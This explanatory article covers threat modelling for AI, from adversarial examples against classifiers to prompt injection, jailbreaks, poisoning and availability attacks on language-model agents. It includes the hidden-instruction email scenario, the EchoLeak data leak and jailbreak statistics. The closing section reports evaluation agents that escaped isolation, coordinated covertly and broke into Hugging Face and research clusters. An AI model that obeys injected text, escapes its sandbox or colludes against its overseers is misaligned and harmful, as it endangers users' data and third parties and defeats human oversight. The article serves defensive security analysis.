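# Threat modelling for generative and general-purpose AI systems

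## What is a threat model, and what did the one for classifiers contain?

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, who might attack it, and what goals, knowledge and capabilities those attackers have. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers write the model down before choosing defences because a defence that stops one attacker may not stop another. A front-door lock, for example, does not stop a lodger who has a key. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its glossary entry *threat modeling*, describes the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and the defence of a system. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners describe it as four questions: what a team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

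Machine learning researchers adopted threat modelling, but for about a decade they mostly used a much narrower version of it. They studied classifiers, which are models that assign each input one label from a fixed set ("cat", "stop sign", "spam"), and usually asked how often the label changes when an attacker alters the input slightly. This version had merits, and much of the later work on general-purpose models (usually large language models, which produce open-ended output for many tasks) grew out of it.

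### The parts of a threat model

Suppose a company sells an email assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads a user's email, browses the web, and writes and sends replies in the user's name. If the user asks it to answer a supplier's question about a delivery date, it finds the thread, checks the carrier's website and sends the answer.

An asset is something of value that an attack could harm. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software teams, lists credit card data, machine learning models and their training data, and intangible things such as customer trust as examples. For the assistant, the obvious asset is the mailbox.

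Security engineers usually sort harm to assets under three properties, which NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004) defines for US government systems. Confidentiality means that only people with permission see the information, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that its users can reach it reliably and on time. A leaked contract is a loss of confidentiality, a forged reply is a loss of integrity, and an assistant that hangs on the morning of a deadline is a loss of availability. Under the standard, agencies rate the damage from losing each property as low, moderate or high. The ratings can differ a lot for the same data, since disclosing public information does little harm but tampering with it may do a lot. A whole system takes the highest rating of anything in it, so one sensitive contract sets the rating for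 a mailbox that otherwise contains only newsletters.

Then there is the attacker. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, split the description into what the attacker wants and what means the attacker has, and they count knowledge among the means. Three terms for knowledge recur throughout the field:

- A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture and its parameters (the numbers that training sets, also called weights).
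- A black-box attacker can send inputs and look at outputs, and knows little or nothing else.
- A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the weights.

An attacker's capabilities are separate from their knowledge, because a person can know everything about a model and still have no way to interact with it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, lists six capabilities for attacks on classifiers and other predictive systems. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code. The fifth is query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that applies when the attacker can add examples to the training data but cannot choose their labels. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds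 limits on the number of queries, computing power and time.

Evaluations usually assume a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the system, even though few real attackers hold a company's weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two reasons for this. The first is that full knowledge allows the strongest attacks, which measure a defence most accurately. The second is that a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out.

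The remaining part is the trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. Microsoft's examples include the boundary between the public internet and a private network. Data that crosses a trust boundary may need to be checked or blocked, and requests often need proof of who sent them and whether the sender is allowed to make them. A stranger's message crosses a trust boundary when it enters the user's inbox.

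A threat model can be clear even if no real attacker fits it. Serban and colleagues note that the attacker it describes is hypothetical, and that whether such an attacker exists is a separate question. A clear threat model is still useful. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, because nobody has specified which attacks count. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other physical systems, attack success rates are also meaningful only under a defined threat model, and rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly.

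### The version for classifiers

In 2004 researchers showed that they could get spam past simple filters by changing the emails. About ten years later two groups independently found that small, deliberate changes could also fool neural networks, and one group named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". The changes to images could be so small that a person saw no difference. The finding surprised people, and a very large literature followed.

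Most of it shares one threat model. Write f for the classifier, x for an image and y for its correct label. The attacker receives x, adds a perturbation δ (a list of small changes, one for each number in the image), and wins if

f(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

This is the untargeted form, in which any wrong label will do. In the targeted form, the attacker needs one particular wrong label. ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is the maximum allowed. With p = 0, the measure is a count of how many numbers changed. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs. With p = ∞, it is the largest change to any single number, so every pixel may change, but by at most ε.

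A common bound for the last of these is ε = 8/255. Digital images store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A bound of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Although each change is small, all the values can change at once. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values with up to 17 options each, which allows as many as 17 to the power 3,072 alterations.

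Nobody can try every allowed change to an image, so the attacker searches. Training the classifier already involves a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. A white-box attacker can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel (the gradient), change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, bring any value outside the bound back within it, and repeat.

The score is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the worst alteration the threat model allows. Take an invented test set of 1,000 images. The classifier gets 950 right when they are clean, so its ordinary accuracy is 95%. Under attack it gets 480 right:

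robust accuracy = 480 / 1,000 = 48%.

The attack flipped 950 − 480 = 470 images. Another 50 were misclassified from the start, and they also count as errors under attack because leaving an image unchanged is a permitted move. The error rate under attack is therefore 52% of all the images, while the attack success rate is 470/950, or about 49.5% of the images that were originally classified correctly. Papers that quote one figure without its denominator are hard to compare. The measured accuracy under attack, 48%, is an upper limit on the true figure, because the 480 images are those on which one particular search failed, and a better search might break more of them.

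### What the simplification bought

Every part of the threat model is now fixed and measurable. The asset is a correct label, the attacker's means are described by one number, ε, and the only boundary considered is the classifier's input. Two laboratories can therefore test rival defences under identical rules and compare the results, even if they have never been in contact.

The small bound also settles the correct label for an altered image. If the change is tiny, the original label still applies, so a computer can score millions of attacks without a human looking at any of them. The bound was useful even if it did not describe real attackers, because a model that fails this test can hardly pass a harder one. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes resistance to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

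Even so, the problem turned out to be very hard. Rando and colleagues call it a "toy" problem and still judge it largely unsolved.

### Do real attackers play by these rules?

The best-known argument that these threat models rarely match real attacks is *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). The paper surveyed the defence literature and found well over fifty papers that used the same rules, under which the attacker is given a randomly drawn starting image and may change it by at most ε. It then looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example.

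Their best-remembered argument is about stop signs. Many papers motivated the study of small perturbations with the danger that someone might subtly alter a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. An attacker could simply knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow down in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign whatever its classifier's robust accuracy.

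In other cases, the attacker faces a different constraint. A pirate who streams a boxing match past a copyright filter only has to keep the fight watchable. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate a lot of distortion. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so there is no original it must resemble. Gilmer and colleagues order such cases by what the attacker may submit, from indistinguishable changes at one end to any input at all at the other.

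Gilmer and colleagues also tested the strongest defence of the time on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The defence had survived many attempts to break it within its official bound. When they ignored the bound and scribbled on the background, leaving the digit perfectly legible, accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random straight line across the image also worked, with a median of six tries and no access to the model's internals.

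An even simpler attack, which they call the test set attack, is to change nothing and hope for a natural mistake. The invented classifier above gets 50 clean images in 1,000 wrong, so an attacker who can keep submitting ordinary pictures needs about 20 on average to find one it misclassifies. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on clean images, which made this attack easier.

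Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He had helped set up the small-perturbation problem to be deliberately easy to evaluate, but he argued that the number of errors is usually irrelevant to security. In his view, an error that an attacker can find reliably and reuse on other models is worse than a rare accident, so the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. In one comparison, a defended model was worth its lost accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

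Later evidence from the field mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of mathematical optimization. The study would have missed any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong, because the detector would not have marked it as uncertain. But people who tried to fool the face recognition service ID.me in 2020, more than 80,000 times in half a year, also used crude means such as masks and deepfakes.

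Classifier research also studied threats other than small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from their criticism. In 2006 researchers demonstrated poisoning, the corruption of training data or of the model itself, on a system for recognizing computer worms, and in 2008 on spam filters. Others showed how to infer whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data, or how to copy a model by querying it. The narrow threat model still received most of the attention, and classifier research differs from work on language models in emphasis.

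### Language models and agents, in brief

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it produces a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The context is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output, whoever wrote it.

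Training usually has several stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model has many abilities, some of them unwanted. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a much smaller set of carefully written example answers. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model towards responses that the second model scores highly. In these later stages, the developer trains the model to be helpful and to refuse certain requests.

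A different company often builds the product that uses the model. It typically writes a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that its software places at the start of the context. It may add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and copies them into the context. It may also supply tools, which are functions such as "search the inbox" or "send this message" that the model can request by producing text in an agreed format. The model only produces text, so ordinary software around it carries out the request and puts the result back into the context.

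An agent, such as the email assistant, is a system that works in this loop, where its outputs trigger actions and the results return to its context. When the user asks the assistant to answer the supplier, the context at first holds the company's system prompt and the user's request. The assistant then retrieves the email thread, which adds the supplier's words, and the carrier's web page, which adds the carrier's. By the time it sends the reply, its context is a single sequence of tokens from at least four authors, and neither the user nor the company has any particular reason to trust two of them, the supplier and the carrier.

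## Which of those assumptions fail for general-purpose models?

Suppose an attacker sends two systems the same email, which appears to be a routine question about an invoice. Below the signature, the attacker has hidden white text on a white background, instructing any AI assistant to find the user's latest contract and forward it to an outside address.

If a spam filter labels a spam email "not spam", the classifier threat model covers the failure completely. The email has a correct label, the filter gives it the wrong one, and the filter's error count goes up by one.

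The email assistant reads the same message because its user wants a summary of the morning's email. It writes an accurate summary, but it also forwards the contract. An accuracy score based on the summary will record no failure, because the damage happened in a tool call that nobody graded.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has already found phishing emails with hidden instructions, aimed at both people and their AI assistants. Researchers at Aim Security discovered a real attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that closely resembles the contract example. Copilot is an assistant with access to a company's email and documents. As *EchoLeak* (2025) describes it, the attacker sends an employee one email. When the employee later asks Copilot about something sensitive, Copilot's answer includes an image whose web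 address contains the data. The browser leaks the data when it tries to load the image, without the employee clicking on anything.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it and reported no known use of it against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same analysis notes that every component in such an attack can look legitimate in isolation, since an assistant is supposed to read email and look up documents. In December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three more methods of this kind, known as ReLeak.

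### What no longer holds

The assumption that a system has a single task with a right answer fails for general-purpose models. A filter has one job, whereas an assistant summarises, searches, drafts and sends, and its developer wants it to be both helpful and harmless. Rando and colleagues argue that without one defined task, there is no clear criterion for when an attack or a defence has succeeded. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports that, in practice, red-teamers had trouble deciding whether a prompt counted as adversarial when it worked only some of the time, and how to classify an answer that was only partly harmful.

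The assumption that an attacker makes only a small, bounded change to an input fails for language models. The bound ε limited the attacker and kept the original label valid. An attacker who writes to a language model has no original input to stay close to, and can write at any length, in any language, over many turns.

This is worse for a language model because it has no nearby clean input with a known answer. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the difference. The small image in the earlier example already allowed roughly 10 to the power 3,780 alterations, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a message needs about 756 tokens to have that many versions.

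**A forbidden outcome that depends on the input.** "Cat" is an error only if the picture shows something else. The requirement on a classifier is therefore tied to one image x and its label y:

for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) = y.

Now take a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Instructions for a nerve agent are unacceptable whatever the prompt was. Write M for the model, z for an input and F for the set of forbidden outputs. The requirement becomes

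for every z, M(z) ∉ F.

Under the second condition, no input may produce a forbidden output. A computer can check the first condition for any given δ, but it cannot check the second for any given input z until someone defines F, the set of forbidden outputs, and "forbidden" has no formal definition. In practice, researchers use a judge instead, usually another language model. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that a perfect judge would be equivalent to a solution of the whole problem, because the developer could run it on every answer and withhold the ones it flagged.

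Even a good definition of F would count some trivial attacks as successes. If the attacker types out a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is in F, but the attacker has learned nothing.

For agents, the assumption that the forbidden outcome is independent of the input also does not quite hold. Rando and colleagues apply it to jailbreaks, where it mostly works. But an assistant should forward a contract to an outside address if its user asks it to. The same tool call is a breach when the instruction came from a stranger's email. This is prompt injection, in which attacker text in the context overrides the instructions of the application or user. The right behaviour then depends on who wrote which part of the input, and the classifier formula has no symbol for that. Once a tester has fixed the user's task, however, an attack's success is often easy to check, because the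 contract either left the mailbox or did not.

Classifier research assumed that the attacker could not change the model. Even the strongest attacker could only read the weights, since anyone can retrain a classifier to perform badly and studying that attack would have been pointless. The assumption fails for language models with published weights. An attacker can download such a model and fine-tune it until it stops refusing, and can accept worse performance on unrelated tasks. Developers who want a model to withstand this must defend against changes to the input and the weights together, and the space of possible weight changes often has about a thousand times as many dimensions as the input space.

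So far, attackers have a clear advantage over defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, found that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals from downloadable models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) adds that the developer can't patch the weakness afterwards because other people already have copies.

The assumption that training data is clearly separated from other data fails for language models. A classifier learns from a list of distinct, labelled examples, and researchers keep a separate list for testing. A language model learns from much of the internet, where the same passage appears in many places, and developers rarely publish the exact contents. A model may be able to recount most of the plot of *Harry Potter* from encyclopedia entries and reviews without ever having processed the book. This makes it less clear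 whether a given text counts as part of the training data, a distinction that research into privacy attacks depends on.

Deletion is harder to define too. For a classifier, "unlearning" an image means producing a model indistinguishable from one that never saw it, and exact methods for this exist. Developers of language models want to remove a whole subject, such as how to make bioweapons, while keeping virology, and they can't specify that as a list of training examples to delete. The effects of poisoning are also less predictable, because a later stage of training may overwrite what an attacker planted in an earlier one.

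### Harder to solve as well as to define

Someone attacking an image classifier can follow a gradient, changing a pixel from 120 to 121 and using the loss to check whether that helped. Text is made of discrete tokens, so it can't be changed in such small steps, and nobody has a loss function for "harmful". As a stand-in, researchers have searched for a string that makes the model likely to begin with something like "Sure, I can help you with that", hoping that the rest of the answer follows. Rando and colleagues describe this search as extremely inefficient and close to random. They conclude that the best attacks now often come from human experts and that optimization cannot find them, which makes worst-case performance very hard to measure.

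Newer results support part of this. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI assembled jailbreaks from 67 publicly known or similar building blocks. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as biology or cyberattacks. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 random combinations were universal, as were 385 of 500 combinations that one experienced tester put together by hand. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231.

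Human skill clearly helps, but automated attacks have come closer to matching it than Rando and colleagues acknowledge. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used a language model as the attacker, without human experts or gradients, and let it revise its prompts based on the target's replies. On 7,826 harmful requests, the strongest method succeeded on 8.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Claude Fable 5, usually within one or two revisions. Static tricks such as encoding the request succeeded on at most 0.2% of attempts.

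The missing bound also makes defence harder. For classifiers, researchers could sometimes prove that no change within ε would flip a label, or train the model on the worst changes they could find within that bound. Without a bound, developers train against known attacks, put a separate filter around the model, or slightly scramble the input before the model reads it. Nobody can formally state how much security these defences provide, and the original evaluations of several of them turned out to be too optimistic.

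Boreiko and colleagues tried to restore a bound on what an attacker can submit. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary writing, and accepted a jailbreak only if every stretch of eight tokens was probable enough by those counts. They set the limit so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass. This rules out the gibberish that many automated attacks produce, and it let them compare very different attacks on equal terms.

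Requiring prompts to be fluent did not stop the attacks. Across ten open models, the strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time without this rule and 82% after Boreiko and colleagues adapted it to the rule. The rule also restores only one of ε's two functions. It constrains the attacker, but a fluent prompt can still contain any request, so someone must still decide whether the answer is harmful.

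### Is the complaint fair?

One of several opposing views that Rando and colleagues discuss is that the field has simply matured. On this view, small perturbations were always a toy problem, and the problems look messier now because researchers study attackers who do whatever works. Rando and colleagues reply that research can have two legitimate purposes. Showing that a deployed model will help with something dangerous is worthwhile even if nobody can define "dangerous" precisely. Scientific understanding, however, needs problems that researchers can state formally, and a field that can't solve those has little hope of solving vague ones.

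Researchers disagree about how much the toy problem achieved. Boreiko and colleagues credit the shared threat model with significant progress in computer vision, while Rando and colleagues stress that the problem is still largely unsolved. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), an ordinary image classifier had 2% accuracy under a standard attack with ε = 8/255. Training on attacked images raised that to 52%, a real improvement that still left the model failing on about half of the attacked images. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 93% to 83%.

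Eykholt and colleagues criticise the old rules for a different reason. They think the rules favoured attackers, who could query a model without limit and unobserved, while defenders could only modify the model. They instead let the defender watch for suspiciously similar queries. An attacker with full knowledge of a classifier trained on attacked images won all 100 trials without a detector, but only 7 when one such detector was added. Padding the attack with innocent queries helped the attacker, and enough padding beat the detector almost completely, but it took the attacker more time and required a good guess at how far back the detector checked.

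The email security company Proofpoint included its spam model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent it many emails, collected the scores, trained a copy of the model and designed emails that got past the original. Removing the scores from the headers would have made this attack much harder without any change to the model.

The objection is right that the real problems matter most, but wrong if it assumes they are unbounded. Real attackers have budgets and user accounts, and defenders sometimes notice them. Observation can supply a bound. The spam research that Gilmer and colleagues praise, for example, studied an attack spammers were already using, which was to misspell the words that filters look for. The reply is also weak in one respect, because slow progress on small formal problems doesn't mean a deployed system can't become safer. The company behind the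 email assistant could stop it from sending attachments to unknown addresses without solving anything in robustness theory. Rando and colleagues worry that layers of protection around a model make it too opaque to test, but this concern applies much less to a plain rule on where attachments may go than to secret filters.

Another view is that jailbreaks are easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a language model only has to consistently avoid certain outputs, whereas an image classifier must both label guacamole "guacamole" and never give a cat that label. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers. Methods that look for signs of harmful behaviour in a model's internal activity seem promising, but later attacks defeated similar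 detectors for adversarial images.

A model that refuses every request satisfies "M(z) ∉ F", because the formula doesn't require the model to be useful. Most of the difficulty is in keeping outputs out of F while remaining useful. Timm and colleagues ran into this when they wrote their test requests. Someone who asks how to get a gun for a mass shooting can leave out the purpose and ask an ordinary question. The researchers therefore wanted requests whose content was harmful whatever the stated reason, and had two experts rate each one. The experts still partly disagreed about requests in chemistry and explosives.

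The argument has some force for subjects with few innocent uses. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's team, reports that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Most of the gap probably comes from the money and attention that developers have spent on biology, but AISI also suggests that subjects with fewer benign applications may be easier to defend.

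### Are newer models harder to attack?

This is the most testable objection, and Rando and colleagues grant that it may hold in general. They reply that models have improved mainly against typical attacks and barely against the worst ones, and that researchers who can't evaluate defences properly can't be sure of the trend anyway.

The effort needed to jailbreak a leading system can change a lot in a short time. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system, and over 7 hours in another released six months later. They still broke every system they had tested up to the end of 2025. By July 2026, Timm and colleagues had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they used only fixed attacks that did not adapt to the target, and they call their test a minimum bar.

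AISI attributes the gains in resistance to attack to the effort that companies put into safeguards. It found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance (R² = 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). Newer models in a family are not always more resistant, either. Expert-guided testing found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the other four domains stayed about as bad or got worse. The two attack methods that Franco ran against all three Anthropic models succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Some of that last increase may come from the more recent attacker model that Franco used against Fable 5.1.

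Rando and colleagues' reply therefore still holds, but it understates the gains. Raising the expert work required from ten minutes to seven hours will stop many people who would have managed ten minutes, and a threat model that includes the attacker's budget should count that as security. But seven hours is only what one team needed. Someone with a better idea may need less, and for the most serious kinds of misuse a single success could be enough.

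### Simpler problems on purpose

Researchers could replace the real problem, which is hard to define, with a simpler one that can be defined precisely. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* proposes this, with a formal definition of robustness and deliberately narrow datasets. In one suggested task, the model holds a secret string, and the attacker wins by extracting it. F is then a single string, and a program can search the output for it without anyone having to judge what is harmful.

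The paper acknowledges that results on such a task may not carry over to real misuse, that a good score may create false confidence, and that a test of the model alone will miss attacks on the system around it. Small details matter even in the toy version, where an attacker can defeat a plain text search by getting the model to write the key backwards. An agreed threat model can also hold back work on other kinds of threat, which Boreiko and colleagues mention happened with classifiers in computer vision.

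The proposal still seems worth adopting for research, provided that people use the test only to rule models out. A model that gives up its key to a stranger should not have access to anyone's mailbox. But a model may keep its key and still forward the contract, because the hidden-key task doesn't include a mailbox, tools or a second person whose instructions the model is supposed to follow.

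## Who attacks an AI system, and can the model itself be an attacker?

An attack on the email assistant could come from its user, the company that sells it, the other companies that supplied its model and data, or any of the many strangers whose messages it reads. These potential attackers have different goals and means. Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative systems by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls, in a taxonomy whose current edition dates from March 2025.

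### Four objectives and four capabilities

Three of the attackers' objectives are to damage availability, integrity and privacy. These match the properties in the US government standard described earlier, except that "privacy" replaces "confidentiality" and also covers secrets about the model, such as its weights. The remaining objective is misuse, defined as getting around restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use.

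They also list four capabilities:

- Training data control means inserting or changing some of the examples from which the model learns.
- Query access means sending the model requests and seeing its replies. Some services also return the probability of each token, which gives an attacker more to work with.
- Resource control means changing the documents, web pages or other material that the system reads while in use.
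- Model control means changing the weights, either in a downloaded copy or through a service that lets customers fine-tune a model.

Control of the input was the closest item to resource control on the list for classifiers. But an attacker with resource control may never interact with the system directly. They publish a page or send an email, and wait for the system to read it.

The table gives one example for each combination. Most come from Vassilev and colleagues, some of them adapted here.

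| Objective | Training data control | Query access | Resource control | Model control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Poisoned examples make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain name appears | A customer sends requests that take as much computation as possible | A web page contains an instruction not to use the search tool | None listed |
| Integrity | Poisoned code makes a programming assistant suggest insecure code | A user gets a company's chatbot to run the user's own commands on its database | A web page makes the assistant recommend a fraudulent product | A supplier offers a model with a backdoor that survives the buyer's fine-tuning |
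| Privacy | A planted trigger phrase makes the model reveal the documents in its context | A user gets a chatbot to repeat its confidential system prompt | An email makes the assistant forward private messages | A customer fine-tunes a model until it reproduces personal details from its training data |
| Misuse | A planted phrase works as a jailbreak for any request | A user jailbreaks a model to get instructions for a weapon | A user asks the model to read a web page that contains a jailbreak | Someone downloads a model and trains away its refusals |

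An attack that fits the empty cell is possible. Vassilev and colleagues list corrupted models as a threat to the availability of classifiers and other predictive systems, and a supplier could sell a language model that stops working when it receives a particular signal. Someone else has to run the altered model for the attack to work, because a person who ruins their own downloaded copy harms nobody else.

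Indirect prompt injection can serve every objective in the table, so an analyst can learn little about what is at stake from the technique alone. The columns are more useful for choosing defences because they show where the attacker gets in. For example, checking the sources of training data does not protect against a malicious email, whether its author wants to steal a contract or just cause annoyance.

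The grid excludes conventional attacks by design. Someone who guesses the user's password can read the whole mailbox without using the assistant, and Vassilev and colleagues leave such cases to ordinary security taxonomies. Larger catalogues of techniques, such as MITRE ATLAS and the lists from the software security foundation OWASP, are more useful once an analyst has a particular system to examine.

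### Misuse has a victim outside the system

An attack on an AI system can harm the person who relies on it, as when a stranger's email makes an assistant forward a contract. An attacker can also use the system to harm people who may never have heard of it, as when someone jailbreaks a model to get instructions for a nerve agent. In that case, the system does what the attacker wants and may not fail any of its users, since no private data leaks, the weights don't change, and the service keeps running.

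Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making a system depart from its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker, so a jailbreak could be called a loss of integrity. The separate category is still useful because jailbreaks can hurt people outside the system. A company that counts only its own and its customers' assets would rate most jailbreaks as a minor embarrassment. To rate them properly, it has to count those outsiders among the things it protects.

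Their category is narrower than misuse in the ordinary sense because it requires the attacker to circumvent a technical restriction. A fraudster who asks for a polite letter about an overdue invoice and then sends it to a thousand strangers hasn't circumvented any restriction, and the request looks the same as one from an honest bookkeeper. A threat model limited to the grid will omit this fraudster, although it is a separate question how much the AI model added to what they could have done anyway.

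### Availability attacks and the cost of computation

Attackers traditionally make an online service unavailable by flooding it with requests. With a language model, an attacker can also cause a lot of work with very little text. Vassilev and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a short injected prompt made a model carry out a time-consuming task before answering the user.

Agents make this worse, because an agent's context grows as it works. Suppose an agent starts a task with c tokens in its context, and each step adds d more. The model processes the whole context at every step, so over n steps it processes

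nc + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

Suppose an agent starts with a context of c = 5,000 tokens, adds d = 1,000 after each step, and processes the whole context at every step. A normal task of 5 steps uses 35,000 tokens in total. If a web page contains an instruction that keeps the agent going for 50 steps, the total is 1,475,000. The attacker has multiplied the steps by 10 and the tokens by about 42. Operators can store and reuse earlier computation, which reduces the repeated processing but does not eliminate it.

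The service may never go down during such an attack. If the company pays for its model by the token, the attack raises its monthly bill. The company can limit steps or spending, but an attacker can exploit the limit. If each user has a daily allowance, a few malicious emails in the morning may use it up and leave the user without an assistant for the rest of the day.

Other attacks leave the system running but useless. An injected instruction can forbid the model to use one of its tools. It can tell the model to replace letters with lookalike characters, so that the next piece of software doesn't recognise the text. It can also tell the model to begin its reply with a marker that means "end of text", so that the user gets an empty reply. Researchers have demonstrated these attacks, but demonstrations don't show how often real attackers use them.

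An attacker may also want to use the system's computing power. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, discusses inputs that make a model perform a task its owner did not intend. This is an elaborate academic exercise with an image classifier, but with a general-purpose model it can be as simple as asking a retailer's chatbot to do one's homework.

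### Which people have these capabilities?

An ordinary user has query access, and the author of a web page or email has resource control. A data supplier controls some of the training data, and a model supplier controls the model. A competitor is often a customer who uses query access to extract the system prompt or to collect enough answers to train a rival model. An insider, such as an engineer at the company, may have any of the four capabilities without attacking anything first.

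An AI system's suppliers include anyone who contributes data used to train it. Publishers of training datasets sometimes distribute only a list of web addresses, and developers download the contents themselves. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace what is there. Developers also collect ratings of model answers from large numbers of people, any of whom could submit dishonest ratings.

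An attacker can also use another person's access. Someone without an account on a company's system can persuade an employee to paste in a prompt, perhaps by presenting it as a way to tidy spreadsheets. The system then receives the prompt from a trusted user who doesn't know what it does.

The same person can need protection in one scenario and be the adversary in another. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the primary user is the attacker in a jailbreak but is often the one harmed by indirect prompt injection. In one of nccdavid's examples, a model that compares financial records can read several customers' data at once, even though the ordinary interface shows each customer only their own. Each customer is then both a possible thief and a possible victim, and nothing about their accounts distinguishes the two. The same is true of the supplier who writes to the email assistant. Their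 next message could contain an injection, but a third party might also be after their confidential prices, which are already in the user's mailbox.

Which defences make sense depends on who the attacker is. If the assistant asks the user for confirmation before it sends a contract to an outside address, that may well stop an attack by a stranger, because the user has good reason to refuse. It does nothing if the user is an employee stealing the contract. A threat model therefore has to state who is attacking and whom the system should protect in each scenario, rather than rely on a single list of trusted and untrusted people.

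### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

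OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on their tasks began leaving messages for one another in an internal service meant for installing software packages. They also used that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, with the help of login credentials left exposed online, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

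Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July. By then agents had also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined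 in.

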